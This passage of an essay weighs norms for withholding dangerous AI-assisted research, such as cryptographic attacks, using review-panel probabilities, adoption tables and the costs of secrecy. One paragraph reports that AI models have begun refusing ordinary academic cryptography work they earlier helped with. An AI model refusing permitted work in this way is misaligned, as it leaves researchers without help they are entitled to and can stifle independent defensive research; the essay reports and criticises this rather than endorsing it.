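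The timing of publication can also protect a researcher's credit. One of the Partnership's suggestions is to hold a result until a particular event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. Once four other papers are certain to appear, keeping hers secret achieves nothing, and the researcher could publish it with advice for defenders.

Review also gives researchers a second opinion. In the earlier case, ten researchers each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly publishing the same harmful result, so the chance that at least one would publish it was 65 per cent. If each researcher instead follows the majority view of a panel of three equally reliable people, including the researcher, each panel has a 2.8 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance of publication falls to 25 per cent. The panels also mean that twenty more people know the result. If each of them has a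 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the overall chance that it becomes public is 38 per cent, still well below 65 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the panel members judge independently. Three colleagues who share an employer and a bonus scheme may make the same mistake. When companies review their own papers, publication depends on the most permissive company rather than the most permissive researcher. This helps if individuals vary more than companies do.

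A common rule would also prevent some accidents that careful people can't avoid alone. A conference may reject a paper because the researchers withheld their data, or a funder may insist that they publish everything. In another of the Partnership's examples, a company delays a system while it works on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without safeguards.

### Whom the norms miss

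The benefit depends heavily on how many groups follow the norm. In the next table, a group that follows the norm has a 30 per cent chance of publishing, a group that ignores it has an 80 per cent chance, and the researcher stays silent in every case.

| Other groups that follow the norm | Chance of the attacks | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | $110 million |
| Five | 93% | $103 million |
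| Eight | 63% | $69 million |
| All ten | 35% | $39 million |

If only five of the ten groups follow a norm against publishing, it achieves about a tenth of what it would if all ten followed it. Even if those five never published, the other five would still bring about the attacks 74 per cent of the time. This is the colleague's argument applied to a whole community instead of one person.

Conference rules affect only people who want to present at conferences. Intelligence agencies and start-ups that sell attack tools have no papers to submit. Each company's review covers only its own research, and staff who find it too strict can move to a rival. US export law has little effect on a laboratory in Shenzhen that makes the same discovery with its own staff and models. A norm of withholding research can also increase the reward for publishing, because a group that publishes while ten others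 hold back gets all the attention.

A norm against publishing does not stop other people from rediscovering a result. At best, it slows them down by keeping helpful papers and rumours out of circulation. Several guests at the 2019 dinner thought it was better to act before a project began, when a laboratory can still decide not to build the dangerous thing. This avoids creating a secret to keep, but it works only when people can foresee the danger. The researcher, for example, may have found her attack by accident while testing defences.

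A norm can still help if only some groups follow it. Suppose only five of the ten other groups could find the method. If the researcher stays silent and persuades two of those five to do the same, at most three papers will appear, one fewer than the attacks require. The groups most likely to make a difficult discovery first are often the largest laboratories, and there are few enough of them to talk to one another.

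### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy keeps out people who could correct mistakes, as when scientists withheld the sequence of a supposedly untreatable botulinum toxin. It can also leave the public guessing about how serious a problem is. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, described the situation on 4 December, the day before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their cryptographic findings. The US government had said that some encryption in use was weaker than people thought, but had not said which encryption. The agency in charge of civilian standards had given no technical details. People were confusing the secret findings with the lattice results that Anthropic had already published. As Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew the truth had promised to stay silent, and any who spoke would risk losing access to the most important event of their career.

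An outside panel can answer much of this objection by publishing its judgement of how serious a finding is without revealing the method. But the panel needs access, and a company that can withdraw that access can influence what the panel says. The panel's judgement would be more credible if the company promised access in writing before it knew what the panel would conclude.

Failed attacks also go unreported. CIRG asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt took. If a strong model works on a cipher for a month and fails to break it, everyone who relies on the cipher has reason to feel safer, and the result is of little help to an attacker. Laboratories have no good safety reason to withhold most of these results.

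A good deal of safety research also goes unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that this was true of much of the company's safety work. Lack of time may explain most of this, since writing a paper takes weeks. Other laboratories then have to repeat the work or build their models without it. Some results are dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards, but laboratories can share these with one another. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how well it works, and academics aren't part of it.

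Restrictions can also extend from a result to the tools used to find it. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that AI models have begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic cryptography, including work the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the restrictions could stifle independent research and give the NSA a degree of control it has sought at various times for half a century.

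His worry is more serious than the old one about voluntary review. In the 1980s a cryptographer could ignore the agency's advice and publish, because she needed only paper and a pencil. If the best work now depends on models that a handful of companies run, the agency would only need to persuade those companies. Defenders would then learn about weaknesses only when the agency and the companies chose to tell them. Giving vetted academics full access to the models would reduce the harm, especially if universities or several governments did the vetting. A vetted person could still misuse that access, but the companies already run that risk with their own staff.

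Finally, a company can claim to be withholding research for safety when it is protecting a trade secret. The Partnership on AI lists this as one way publication norms could go wrong. Companies have kept safety information secret for commercial reasons before. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars kept crash data to themselves partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

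Outsiders have to infer a company's motives for withholding research from its other actions. A company that fears misuse has reason to tell defenders about the result, let an independent reviewer see it in confidence, and set a date for reconsidering the decision. It also has reason to stop selling the capability it says is too dangerous to describe. If it does none of these things, its rivals will probably conclude that caution is a pretext, and they will be less willing to withhold their own research when the danger is real.
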